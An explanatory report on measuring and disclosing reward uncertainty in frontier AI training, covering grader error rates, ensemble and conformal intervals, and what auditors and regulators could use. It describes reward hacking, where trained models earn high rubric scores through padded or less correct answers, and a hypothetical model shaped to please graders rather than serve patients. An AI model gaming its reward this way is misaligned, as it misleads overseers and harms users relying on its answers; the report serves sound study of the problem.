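# Reporting Reward Uncertainty to Auditors and Regulators of Frontier AI Training

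## What is reward uncertainty, and who would use a report of it?

Reward uncertainty is how far the score used to train an AI model may differ from the judgment the score stands in for. Developers train frontier models, today's most capable general-purpose AI systems, partly by adjusting them to score higher. The scores come from people's recorded preferences, other AI models and software tests, any of which can be wrong. Developers can estimate some of this error statistically. Whether they should share those estimates with auditors, regulators or the public depends on what the estimates measure and who could act on them.

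### Reinforcement learning and the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A grader is anything that assigns a reward. The task setting, its tools and its grader together make up a training environment. For a programming task, the environment might be a folder of code, a command line and a set of tests.

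A few lines of code can grade a maths problem with a known answer, but not a letter of condolence or the explanation of a diagnosis. For tasks like these, developers have usually used a reward model, a second model that predicts how good people would find an answer. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, describes the next steps of the standard procedure. The reward model scores both answers, and the gap between the scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the first. A gap of zero means a predicted even split, and a gap of one point means that about 73% of people are predicted to choose the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model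 to get high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Only the differences between rewards are meaningful. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change any prediction, so an outsider cannot interpret "a reward of 4.2, plus or minus 0.3" until someone translates it into preferences or errors. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard reward models give one number per answer and no measure of uncertainty. Training against an imperfect number can produce answers that score well without being better, such as flattering or padded ones. This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

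### Many graders, many error rates

A single reward model no longer describes frontier training well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes rule-based checks and test cases for work that is easy to verify. For everything else, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with the language model being trained, which grades answers against a rubric and so practices judging as well as answering. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different domains before combining them, and set different length penalties for different reasoning modes, so two runs on the same question could receive different rewards.

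*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for judging an answer to a given prompt. In the simplest version, each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. Training one model can also involve many graders. *LegoEnv* (2026), a study of automatically assembled training tasks, used 1,516 environments to train one mid-sized model, each graded by its own check.

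Error rates differ between these graders, and the same grader's error rate can differ between subjects. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several candidate graders with the majority vote of three stronger models, criterion by criterion. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, wrongly credited an answer in 10.3% of its judgments on medical questions and 19.8% on science questions. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8% and 5.5%. A developer using GPT-4o-mini for both subjects could truthfully report an average of about 15%, which would be too high for medicine and too low for science. With hundreds of graders, an overall error figure would mostly reflect how the developer chose to weight them.

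### Three sources of error in one grader

A hypothetical grader scores medical answers. Its training data included few cases about children, the people who labelled the data disagreed about tone, and its criteria reward longer answers.

The shortage of children's cases creates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and would shrink with more data of the right kind. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the kind of data matters with a small construction. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, and a hidden fact settles the labels in a second region, which has no examples. More examples from the first region do not reduce the doubt about the second at all, whereas one example from the second can remove it. The medical grader's position is less extreme because adult medicine carries some information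 about children, but a developer who doubles the labelled data by collecting more of the same may barely reduce the paediatric error. Young also shows that when the missing region makes up a small share of new data, the amount needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. A reported figure for epistemic uncertainty is therefore of little use without a description of the data that would reduce it.

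Disagreement about tone is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, the variation that remains even with unlimited data. Some labellers want a blunt answer and others a gentle one. Adding another thousand labellers would measure this split more precisely but wouldn't remove the disagreement. The grader must still give each answer a single number.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives a reason not to file all disagreement under this heading. It analyses 60,896 judgments by physicians on AI answers in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria. The physicians, usually two to a case, split on 22.5% of cases. When the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of a split were about two and a half times those for a question with no such problem. When medicine itself had no settled answer, the odds were no higher.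 For example, if a question omits the patient's age, one physician might picture an adult and the other a toddler, and adding the age might resolve the split. Still, these gaps in the question explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and none of the factors tested explained most of it.

So the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is partly a matter of choice. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, uses "aleatoric" for ambiguity in the human data and "epistemic" for the reward model's own uncertainty. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, the same error can count as either kind, depending on the definitions and the class of model. A developer who calls a disagreement irreducible is therefore making an assumption, and the report should state it.

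The reward for length is an example of misspecification, which is error from wrong assumptions in the reward's design. Collecting more labels under the same criteria would only make the grader reward padding more consistently. Mahmoud and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a small open-weight model on medical questions with the better of their two graders. Judges applying the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same panel working without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and almost three for conciseness. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and 8.6% to mistakes or faults it should avoid. They call the link between this weighting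 and the results a correlation, though the weighting seems the most likely cause.

Their design also separates a grader's mistakes from flaws in the criteria. A stronger grader can catch a weaker one's mistake in crediting a criterion that the answer fails to meet, but if the criterion itself is bad, both graders will apply it faithfully and agree. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for flawed criteria by planting one medical error in an otherwise unchanged answer and grading both versions. The score often did not change. In their lead example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about the same as the safe one. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the planted errors and judged in 80.3% of reviews that the error would change diagnosis or management. Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact to check, and worse on errors that the rubric's writers had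 not anticipated. When the criteria miss an error, repeating the grading a hundred times would give a very narrow interval around the score but would not correct it.

### Benchmark scores, model confidence and learned goals

Three other things are easy to confuse with reward uncertainty. This confusion is likely in system cards, the public documents in which developers describe a model's testing and risks at release.

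A benchmark score measures the finished model on a fixed set of questions. Its error bar usually shows only how much the score might change with a different sample of questions. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their own intervals cover the choice of evaluation prompts but not the variation between training runs, because their budget allowed only one run per configuration. A benchmark score can be precise even when the reward used to train the model was badly off. The score and the reward can also share an error. If a developer trains on rubrics and then tests on similar ones, a grader that missed an overdose in training may miss it again in the test.

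The trained model's confidence concerns the answers it gives users. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) explains calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, with a system that reads eye scans. If the system is well calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease should show disease. The paper adds that a system that is well calibrated in the laboratory may not remain so when the kind of data changes. The model's calibration doesn't measure how reliable the grader is. A medical model could state its confidence accurately and still be long-winded because of a faulty reward. Where one model both answers and grades, as at DeepSeek, poor calibration and faulty rewards can have the same cause, since a false belief about children's doses could affect both the answer and its grade.

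The last distinction matters most for safety. Reinforcement learning changes a model in whatever way raises the reward, but it does not make the reward the model's aim. Even with a perfect medical grader, one model might earn full marks because training had shaped it to look after patients, and another because training had shaped it to produce whatever graders approve. Their answers on the training cases would be identical, and the error in the reward would be zero for both, but they could behave differently on a case unlike any in training. A developer could not find out which of the two it had built by measuring the reward more accurately.

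*LegoEnv* provides a modest example, though it concerns skills and habits rather than goals. During reinforcement learning, the training reward kept rising after the pass rate on test tasks had levelled off at 38% to 41%, which was not a statistically significant gain over the starting rate of 37.6%. Supervised training, in which a model imitates worked examples, gave a more informative result. Two weaker models scored five to eight points lower on a test of recognising requests that call for no action. Every training request had asked for some change, so nothing in the training favoured declining. The models would have picked up the habit of making changes even if every individual check had been correct.

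### Readers and their decisions

A developer's safety team has the most immediate use for a figure on reward uncertainty, because it can still change the training. It decides whether to continue a run, replace a grader, rewrite criteria or pay for paediatric labels. An error rate measured before training is not enough for these decisions. In the medical run with the cheap grader, Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% over the run while the training reward kept rising. Performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the better grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. A team watching only the reward would have thought the run was successful, but the rejected share would have given it grounds to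 stop early or pay for the more expensive grader.

An external auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's safety claims or controls. It decides whether the evidence supports a claim and where to investigate further. A claim like "Our medical grader agrees with experts 92% of the time" is hard to audit without the rate for each subject, the number of cases behind each rate, and the identity of the experts, who may be other models. A small sample alone can change the auditor's conclusion. If the grader made no mistakes on 30 children's cases, its true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. An auditor who learned that the claim rested on 30 cases would probably ask for more, or grade a new sample independently.

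A regulator may have to decide whether to demand more testing, require a correction or limit a use, within its legal powers. It also has to treat companies alike, so it needs figures that are comparable across them, ideally from the same cases and the same reference panel. For a regulator worried about dosing errors in children, an upper bound on how often the grader gives high marks to a dangerous answer would be more relevant than the grader's average agreement with doctors. The regulator would also want to know how much of the training relied on graders whose error nobody had measured. If most of it did, the regulator should not base its decision on a low error rate for the rest.

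The case for reporting reward uncertainty is weakest for the general public. A parent deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a child's fever needs to know how often the finished product gives bad advice about children, and the error in a training reward is at best indirect evidence of that. A percentage would probably change few people's behaviour, though a plain statement that the developer never checked its medical grader on children's cases might have more effect. Researchers and journalists who read system cards closely could do more with error rates by subject, especially if they could compare them with the previous model's.

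## How is uncertainty about a learned reward estimated?

A standard reward model gives one score per answer, without an error estimate. To estimate the error, a developer can train several reward models and see how far their scores differ, or compare the scores with human ratings held back from training. Because these methods measure different things, they can give very different intervals for the same answer.

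### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, the sigmoid, is what turns a one-point gap into a 73% chance. Training reduces the average, over all the labelled pairs, of

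loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model gave the chosen answer a 90% chance, the loss for that pair is 0.11. The loss rises to 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 10%, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

The formula already allows for aleatoric uncertainty. A predicted 67% chance for A means that people will choose B about a third of the time, however much data the developer collects. The model treats the rewards themselves as fixed numbers that the developer does not know exactly, so uncertainty about them is purely epistemic, as *RewardUQ* explains. Because of this assumption, if half the labellers strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the model can only place the two rewards close together, as it would for two answers that nobody can tell apart.

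The labels also don't record how sure people were, so a slight preference for A looks the same as a certain one. Hahami and colleagues argue that this makes the predicted probabilities less reliable. They suggest recording a degree of confidence with each choice and training on the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded confidence.

### Ensembles and dropout

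An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, usually from different random starting points and sometimes on different samples of the data. The mean of their scores serves as the reward, and their standard deviation, u, serves as the uncertainty. For K models,

u = √[ Σ (each model's reward − mean reward)² / (K − 1) ]

The reward interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of u that the developer chooses. Subtracting the top of B's interval from the bottom of A's and applying the sigmoid gives the lower bound on the chance that people prefer A to B. Subtracting the bottom of B's interval from the top of A's and applying the sigmoid gives the upper bound.

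The spread is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The models tend to agree where the training data determine the reward, and can differ where data are scarce. An error that all the models share does not show up in the spread.

Training many full-size models takes a lot of compute, so *RewardUQ* tested two designs that need less. One trains 20 small networks, called heads, on top of a single frozen language model. The other trains eight LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust every layer of the language model. The heads need less compute than the adapters, but all 20 use the same internal representation of the answer.

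Dropout sampling produces a similar spread of scores from one model. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units, normally only during training. If the developer leaves it on after training and scores the same answer 20 times, the scores vary, and their mean and standard deviation replace the ensemble's. This method is also meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but the width of the spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer sets.

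The version in *RewardUQ* has no separate reward model. It adjusts a language model directly on the preference pairs and reads the reward from how much more likely that model has become to write the answer:

r(A) = λ log [ π(A) / π_ref(A) ] + a constant for the prompt

Here π(A) is the probability that the adjusted model writes A, π_ref(A) is the same probability before the adjustment, and λ sets the scale. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared.

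### A worked example

Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt.

| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Model 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Model 4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Model 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The mean difference of 0.7 gives A a 67% chance of being preferred. With intervals of one standard deviation, A's reward runs from 0.95 to 1.45 and B's from 0.24 to 0.76. The intervals do not overlap, and the bounds on A's chance are 54% and 77%, so an analyst would call this a confident preference for A.

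If the analyst widens the intervals to two standard deviations, A's reward runs from 0.69 to 1.71 and B's from −0.03 to 1.03. The intervals now overlap and the bounds are 42% and 85%, so the same analyst would say that the models cannot separate the answers, even though only the chosen width has changed.

Both pairs of bounds are also much wider than they should be. Model 2 scores both answers high and model 3 scores both low, but all five models score A higher by 0.6 to 0.8. The loss depends only on differences in reward, so two equally good models can have different overall reward levels. The standard deviation of each answer's reward therefore includes these arbitrary offsets as well as real disagreement.

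The analyst can fix this by centring the rewards before comparing models. Subtracting each model's average over the two answers reduces the standard deviation for each answer from about 0.26 to 0.05. Even at two standard deviations, the intervals are then well apart, and A's chance is between 62% and 71%.

*RewardUQ* describes centring as crucial and often overlooked. It trains its ensembles with a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pushes every model towards the same reward level. The penalty does not guarantee that the models reach that level, and its strength must be chosen. After tuning, the ensembles of heads on three of the ten starting models used no centring penalty.

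Five models are also too few to estimate accurately how much their rewards vary. Hahami and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed rewards, the variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%. The same formula, √(2/(K − 1)) for K models, gives an error of about 32% for 20 models.

### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head estimates uncertainty without training many models. A frozen language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·z. The developer starts with a bell-shaped prior over the weights θ, centred on zero, then updates it with the preference data to show which weights are more plausible.

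The exact distribution of plausible weights has no simple formula, so the method uses a Laplace approximation. This is a bell curve centred on the most probable weights, and its width depends on how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from that centre. A matrix H records this:

H = Σ w (z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ + λI

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

The sum runs over the training pairs, with z₁ for the chosen answer and z₂ for the rejected one. The factor w is largest for pairs where the model is least sure which answer is better, and λ sets the strength of the prior. If the two answers in a pair often differed in some feature, the data constrain that feature's weight well, and answers that rely on it get a small u. Answers that rely on features that hardly varied in training get a large u. This uncertainty is epistemic, but it covers only the final weighted sum, not whether the frozen model's features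 are the right ones.

To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out w. Since w is never more than a quarter, this makes u at most half as large as it would be with w included, wherever the data outweigh the prior. A reader who saw only the resulting interval would not know that the developer had left out w.

### Models that predict a mean and a variance

The methods so far treat the reward as a fixed but unknown number. A mean-variance model instead treats it as a normally distributed random variable, and one network predicts its mean and variance from the answer. The variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, such as labellers disagreeing more about jokes than about arithmetic.

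More noise pulls the predicted preference towards an even split. In the five-model example, a reward difference of 0.7 gives A a 67% chance. If each reward also had a variance of 1, the chance would fall to about 63%. A smaller difference of about 0.5 with no noise would also give 63%, so the two explanations cannot be distinguished from a single comparison. The model has to separate them using patterns across many pairs. Even if it succeeds, the variance does not indicate where data is scarce, because a network can predict low noise for a kind of answer it has never seen.

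### Quantile and conformal intervals

Quantile models don't assume that ratings follow a bell curve. They predict several points of the rating distribution, such as the values that 10% and 90% of ratings fall below. They learn these points with the pinball loss, which weights underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 90% point, the loss penalizes an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the average loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the guess. These predictions mainly capture the spread in people's ratings, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

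Conformal prediction corrects such intervals using human ratings kept out of training. Suppose a developer has 99 of these ratings and wants intervals that contain the human rating 90% of the time. The developer measures how far each predicted score is from the human rating, sorts the 99 errors, and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 0.8, every new score gets an interval of plus or minus 0.8. The method doesn't require the errors to follow a particular distribution. The intervals reflect both variation in the ratings and the model's mistakes, but don't show how much comes from each.

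The guarantee requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning roughly that they could have been drawn from the same pool. It also holds only on average, so a medical grader could reach 90% coverage overall with 95% for adults and 50% for children, if children made up one case in nine.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine the two techniques in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model predicts a series of quantiles, which divide the possible rewards into bands of equal probability. For each held-out rating, they count how many neighbouring bands are needed to include it, always using the narrowest group of each size. A high percentile of these counts then sets how many bands every new interval contains. They prove that coverage also approaches the target for almost every individual answer as data accumulate, under stronger assumptions,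 including that the predicted quantiles become accurate and that each rating distribution has a single peak.

They tested the method on three public datasets of rated answers, using 20% of each training set for calibration. They then measured R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explained, on the half of the test answers with the least estimated uncertainty. R² was 0.543 on HelpSteer, 0.794 on UltraFeedback and 0.985 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best alternatives reached 0.527, 0.770 and 0.955, and a model that gave no uncertainty estimates reached 0.357, 0.563 and 0.850 on a random half of the answers. So the intervals helped to pick out reliable scores, though their advantage over other methods was small on the first two datasets.

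These results are weaker evidence about the intervals themselves, because Pan and colleagues do not report how often their intervals contained the human rating, which is the property the theorems concern. They also claim in their abstract to reduce reward hacking, but their experiments include no reinforcement learning. They propose giving answers with wide intervals less influence during training. Their formula for this divides the full width of the interval by a standard normal value, but for a normal distribution it should divide half the width, so it treats each reward as twice as noisy as its interval implies. It would take a training run to find out how much this matters.

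### Calibration

The usual test of predicted preferences is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the predictions into bins, such as all those between 75% and 85%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often people really preferred the answer:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

If a bin's average prediction is 80% and people chose that answer 70% of the time, the bin's gap is 0.10.

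*RewardUQ* adds a calibration error for the bounds. A lower bound counts as wrong only when it is higher than the observed frequency, and an upper bound only when it is lower. For example, if the average lower bound in a bin is 60%, the gap is 0.05 when the observed frequency is 55% and zero when it is 65%. Bounds of 0% and 100% on every pair would score perfectly, so the measure is informative only alongside the width of the intervals.

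To balance accuracy and confidence, the study also has a ranking score. It calls a prediction confident when the two reward intervals do not overlap. If W is the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, C the share it ranks correctly with confidence, and E the share it ranks wrongly with confidence, then

score = C / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − E / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

If a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and is confident about half of its correct rankings and a quarter of its mistakes, then C is 0.40, E is 0.05 and the score is about 0.34. The value 0.2 is the study's compromise between rewarding accuracy and rewarding confidence only where the model is correct.

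### What *RewardUQ* found

The February 2026 study compared the ensemble of heads, the ensemble of adapters, dropout sampling and the Bayesian linear head. It started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and from Skywork models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen 3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The ensemble of adapters and dropout sampling required too much compute to test above 4 billion parameters. The three training sets had about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. The researchers tuned each method on the smallest set and tested every method on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models.

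The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The two designs that keep the language model frozen did much better starting from a Skywork model than from a general-purpose one. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which adjust the whole language model.

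The ranking also depends on interval width. *RewardUQ* used two standard deviations for dropout and the ensemble of heads, but half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. The score defines confidence by whether intervals overlap, so different multiples could have changed the ranking, just as they changed the verdict on answers A and B.

Larger models ranked more pairs correctly up to a point, but their ranking scores improved less and less. The study attributes this slowdown to overconfidence. As models grew, the share of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose. In the calibration plots, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's predictions clustered near 50%, so it was seldom confident, and its predictions further from 50% were slightly too extreme.

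The expected calibration error mostly stayed below 0.10 and the error of the bounds below 0.04, although the error of the bounds rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model. *RewardUQ* calls this level of calibration reasonable, but an average gap approaching ten percentage points would exceed the whole range from 62% to 71% in the five-model example.

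The researchers left out reinforcement learning so that they could assess the quality of the uncertainty estimates separately from the details of a training run. Their results therefore apply to a fixed set of answers. A model in training keeps producing new kinds of answers, and the study does not show whether the intervals would widen when they should.

### Intervals that allow for different labellers

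The methods in *RewardUQ* treat every labeller alike. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the difference in reward by a factor for the labeller:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( c × [r(A) − r(B)] )

The factor c depends on the person's characteristics, such as age, education and familiarity with language models. A person with a large c nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward, one with a c of zero guesses, and one with a negative c tends to pick the answer with the lower reward. The method alternates between estimating the reward and estimating the factors, holding one fixed while it adjusts the other. The interval resembles the Bayesian head's but is wider because the factors are uncertain too.

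In simulations with a known reward, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91.7% to 95.3% of the time. With 600 comparisons, the largest sample, coverage was 94.9% to 95.3% at all four points tested. This confirms the mathematics, but under easy conditions, because the simulated reward depended on three features and the simulated labellers behaved exactly as the formula assumes.

The real data consisted of 42,306 comparisons from a project with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The reward model used 2,048 features from a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. People aged 55 to 64 and those somewhat familiar with language models had higher factors than their comparison groups. Liu and colleagues call the factor "rationality", but that name is questionable because the method uses a single reward for everyone, so a person with consistent but unusual tastes would look irrational.

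They then used the intervals to compare two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts, counting a prompt as a tie if the interval for the difference in reward included zero. With ties counted as half a win, Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, so it won only six more prompts than it lost. On one prompt, which asked for a film review, the rewards were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183. This counted as a tie, even though the second review said Will Smith played a character called James Cameron after naming Cameron as the film's producer.

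Many of these intervals may be too wide. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two rewards, reasoning that the answers are independent because they came from different language models. But the same estimated weights produce both rewards, so an error in a weight affects both. If the two answers have similar features, much of the error cancels in the difference, as the offsets did in the five-model example. The correct variance depends on the difference between the two answers' features, and using it could turn some ties into wins or losses.

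Their last experiment tested whether intervals can improve decisions. A language model wrote up to 128 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one with either the highest reward or the highest lower bound. Picking by lower bound did better in 17 of 20 comparisons across different numbers of answers and variants of the rule. The basic version of the rule produced gains of about 1% to 2%. Another reward model, with 7 billion parameters, judged the answers, so the results show closer agreement with that model and do not directly measure human preferences.

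Hahami and colleagues address how much a developer should deduct from an uncertain reward. Theirs is a theoretical paper without experiments. They replace the single reward with a probability distribution and imagine an adversary who shifts it towards low values, at a cost that depends on a coefficient β. The cautious reward is then

r̃ = −β log E[ e^(−r/β) ]

where E is the average over the distribution. When β is very large, r̃ is the ordinary mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest reward any member of the ensemble gave. For a bell curve, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Developers already use all three rules, and the formula shows what each one assumes.

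The bell-curve version can be badly wrong when there are few models. For answer A in the five-model example, with β at 0.05, the full formula gives 0.97 but the bell-curve version gives 0.55, even though all five models scored A at 0.9 or higher. The bell-curve version would deduct too much, and an auditor who saw only the final reward could not tell where the deduction came from.

### Language-model graders and software tests

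Conformal intervals work much as they do for a reward model when a language model grades answers on a numerical scale. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine methods on graders that rated text from 1 to 5, with a target of 90% coverage. They built the intervals from the probabilities the grader gave to each rating, calibrated them on half of the human-rated examples, and tested them on the other half.

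The results depended heavily on the task. With the method Sheng and colleagues found best overall, the intervals for a summary's factual consistency were 0.6 to 0.7 points wide and contained the human rating about 91% of the time. For coherence, they were 2.3 to 2.6 points wide. On reading-comprehension problems graded by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, one method's intervals averaged 3.8 points on a scale that spans only four points. Another method's intervals averaged 1.9 points but contained the human rating only 69% of the time. The reasoning sets had about 200 examples each, which Sheng and colleagues suggest was too few for good calibration.

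GPT-4o mini's fluency scores were also biased compared with the human ratings, with an average error of two points. Using the midpoint of the calibrated interval instead of the raw score cut the average error to half a point. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends conformal intervals to several graders at once.

A software test normally gives the same verdict each time, so running it again reveals nothing about its error. As *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out, a weak set of tests that accepts a wrong program will accept it on every attempt, and the error does not average out. The developer instead has to compare the test's verdicts with more trustworthy ones and count two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong answer that passes, and a false negative is a correct answer that fails. The average reward for a correct answer is then higher than for a wrong one by

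J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

A perfect test has a J of 1, and a test that passes right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects such rates. On one set of maths problems, a checker that compared final answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model checking the same kind of problem rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. J counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a developer should report the two rates separately.

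The reference can also be wrong. For a set of short programming problems, the original tests passed 15.3% of the programs that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those passed programs were wrong. The extended tests had rejected the rest by mistake, so the first estimate of the original tests' error was about double what it should have been.

None of these estimates comes from training a frontier model. The largest reward model in *RewardUQ* had 32 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues used one with 1.3 billion. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, the trained models rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Sheng and colleagues' largest grader of known size had 72 billion parameters, and they used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. A frontier developer could apply the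 same methods but would have to measure the error rates and interval widths again. Overconfidence changed with model size even between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, so figures from small models are a poor guide to those for much larger ones.

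## Which errors in the reward do the estimates miss?

An interval around a reward covers only the errors its method can detect. It can miss a mistake that every model in an ensemble makes, and it can become outdated once training changes the answers being scored. Some questions also remain unresolved however much preference data a developer collects, and a narrow interval can hide that too.

### Mistakes that all the models share

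Suppose five reward models score a long answer whose true reward is 1.0. They give it 1.7, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 1.9, because all five learned from the same labels that longer is better. The mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the mean runs from 1.6 to 2.0, far above the true reward. If the models correctly give an equally good short answer 1.0, they predict that 69% of people will choose the long one, when in fact people choose each answer half the time.

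*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a language-model judge's score as the true reward plus a bias and random noise. Averaging several judges' scores reduces the noise but not any bias the judges share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for training. As an ensemble of reward models grows, training on its average reward approaches the result of training on the average of infinitely many such models, so any bias in that average carries over to the result.

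The number of models in an ensemble can therefore be misleading. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as a smaller number of independent judges would:

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred to just under two. Afrin and Shihab (2026) use this formula in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, but they also prove that no one can determine the judges' shared error from their scores alone. If the long answer in the example above really deserved 1.8, every model's error would be 0.8 smaller, but the five scores and the disagreement between them would be the same. A developer therefore needs outside evidence, such as expert ratings or problems with known answers, to tell how large the shared error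 is.

The outside evidence also contains errors. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a single reference looks like an error shared by all the judges, so a noisy reference makes the ensemble appear worse than it is. Two references with independent errors solve this, because the noise cancels when the analyst compares the two sets of apparent errors. Independence is easier to defend for a software check and a human expert than for two similar language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the three models on their reference panel with human graders. The models scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 100, which is about as well as human graders agree with one another. However, the panel and the training grader could still share errors.

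### How the true reward falls while the measured reward rises

An interval can be accurate when training starts and wrong by the end, because training moves the model towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the score that the gold model gave its answers.

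They measured how far the language model had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model answers as it did at the start and grows as its answers become less like the original ones. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n means writing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the rate of early improvement and β determines how soon the improvement turns into a loss.

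For example, if α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, picking the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and a true gain of 0.8. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of 0.9, the highest possible. Beyond that the gain shrinks. The best of 24 million answers would have a gain of only 0.8, although its proxy score would be the highest of the three. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

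Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline came later. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model.

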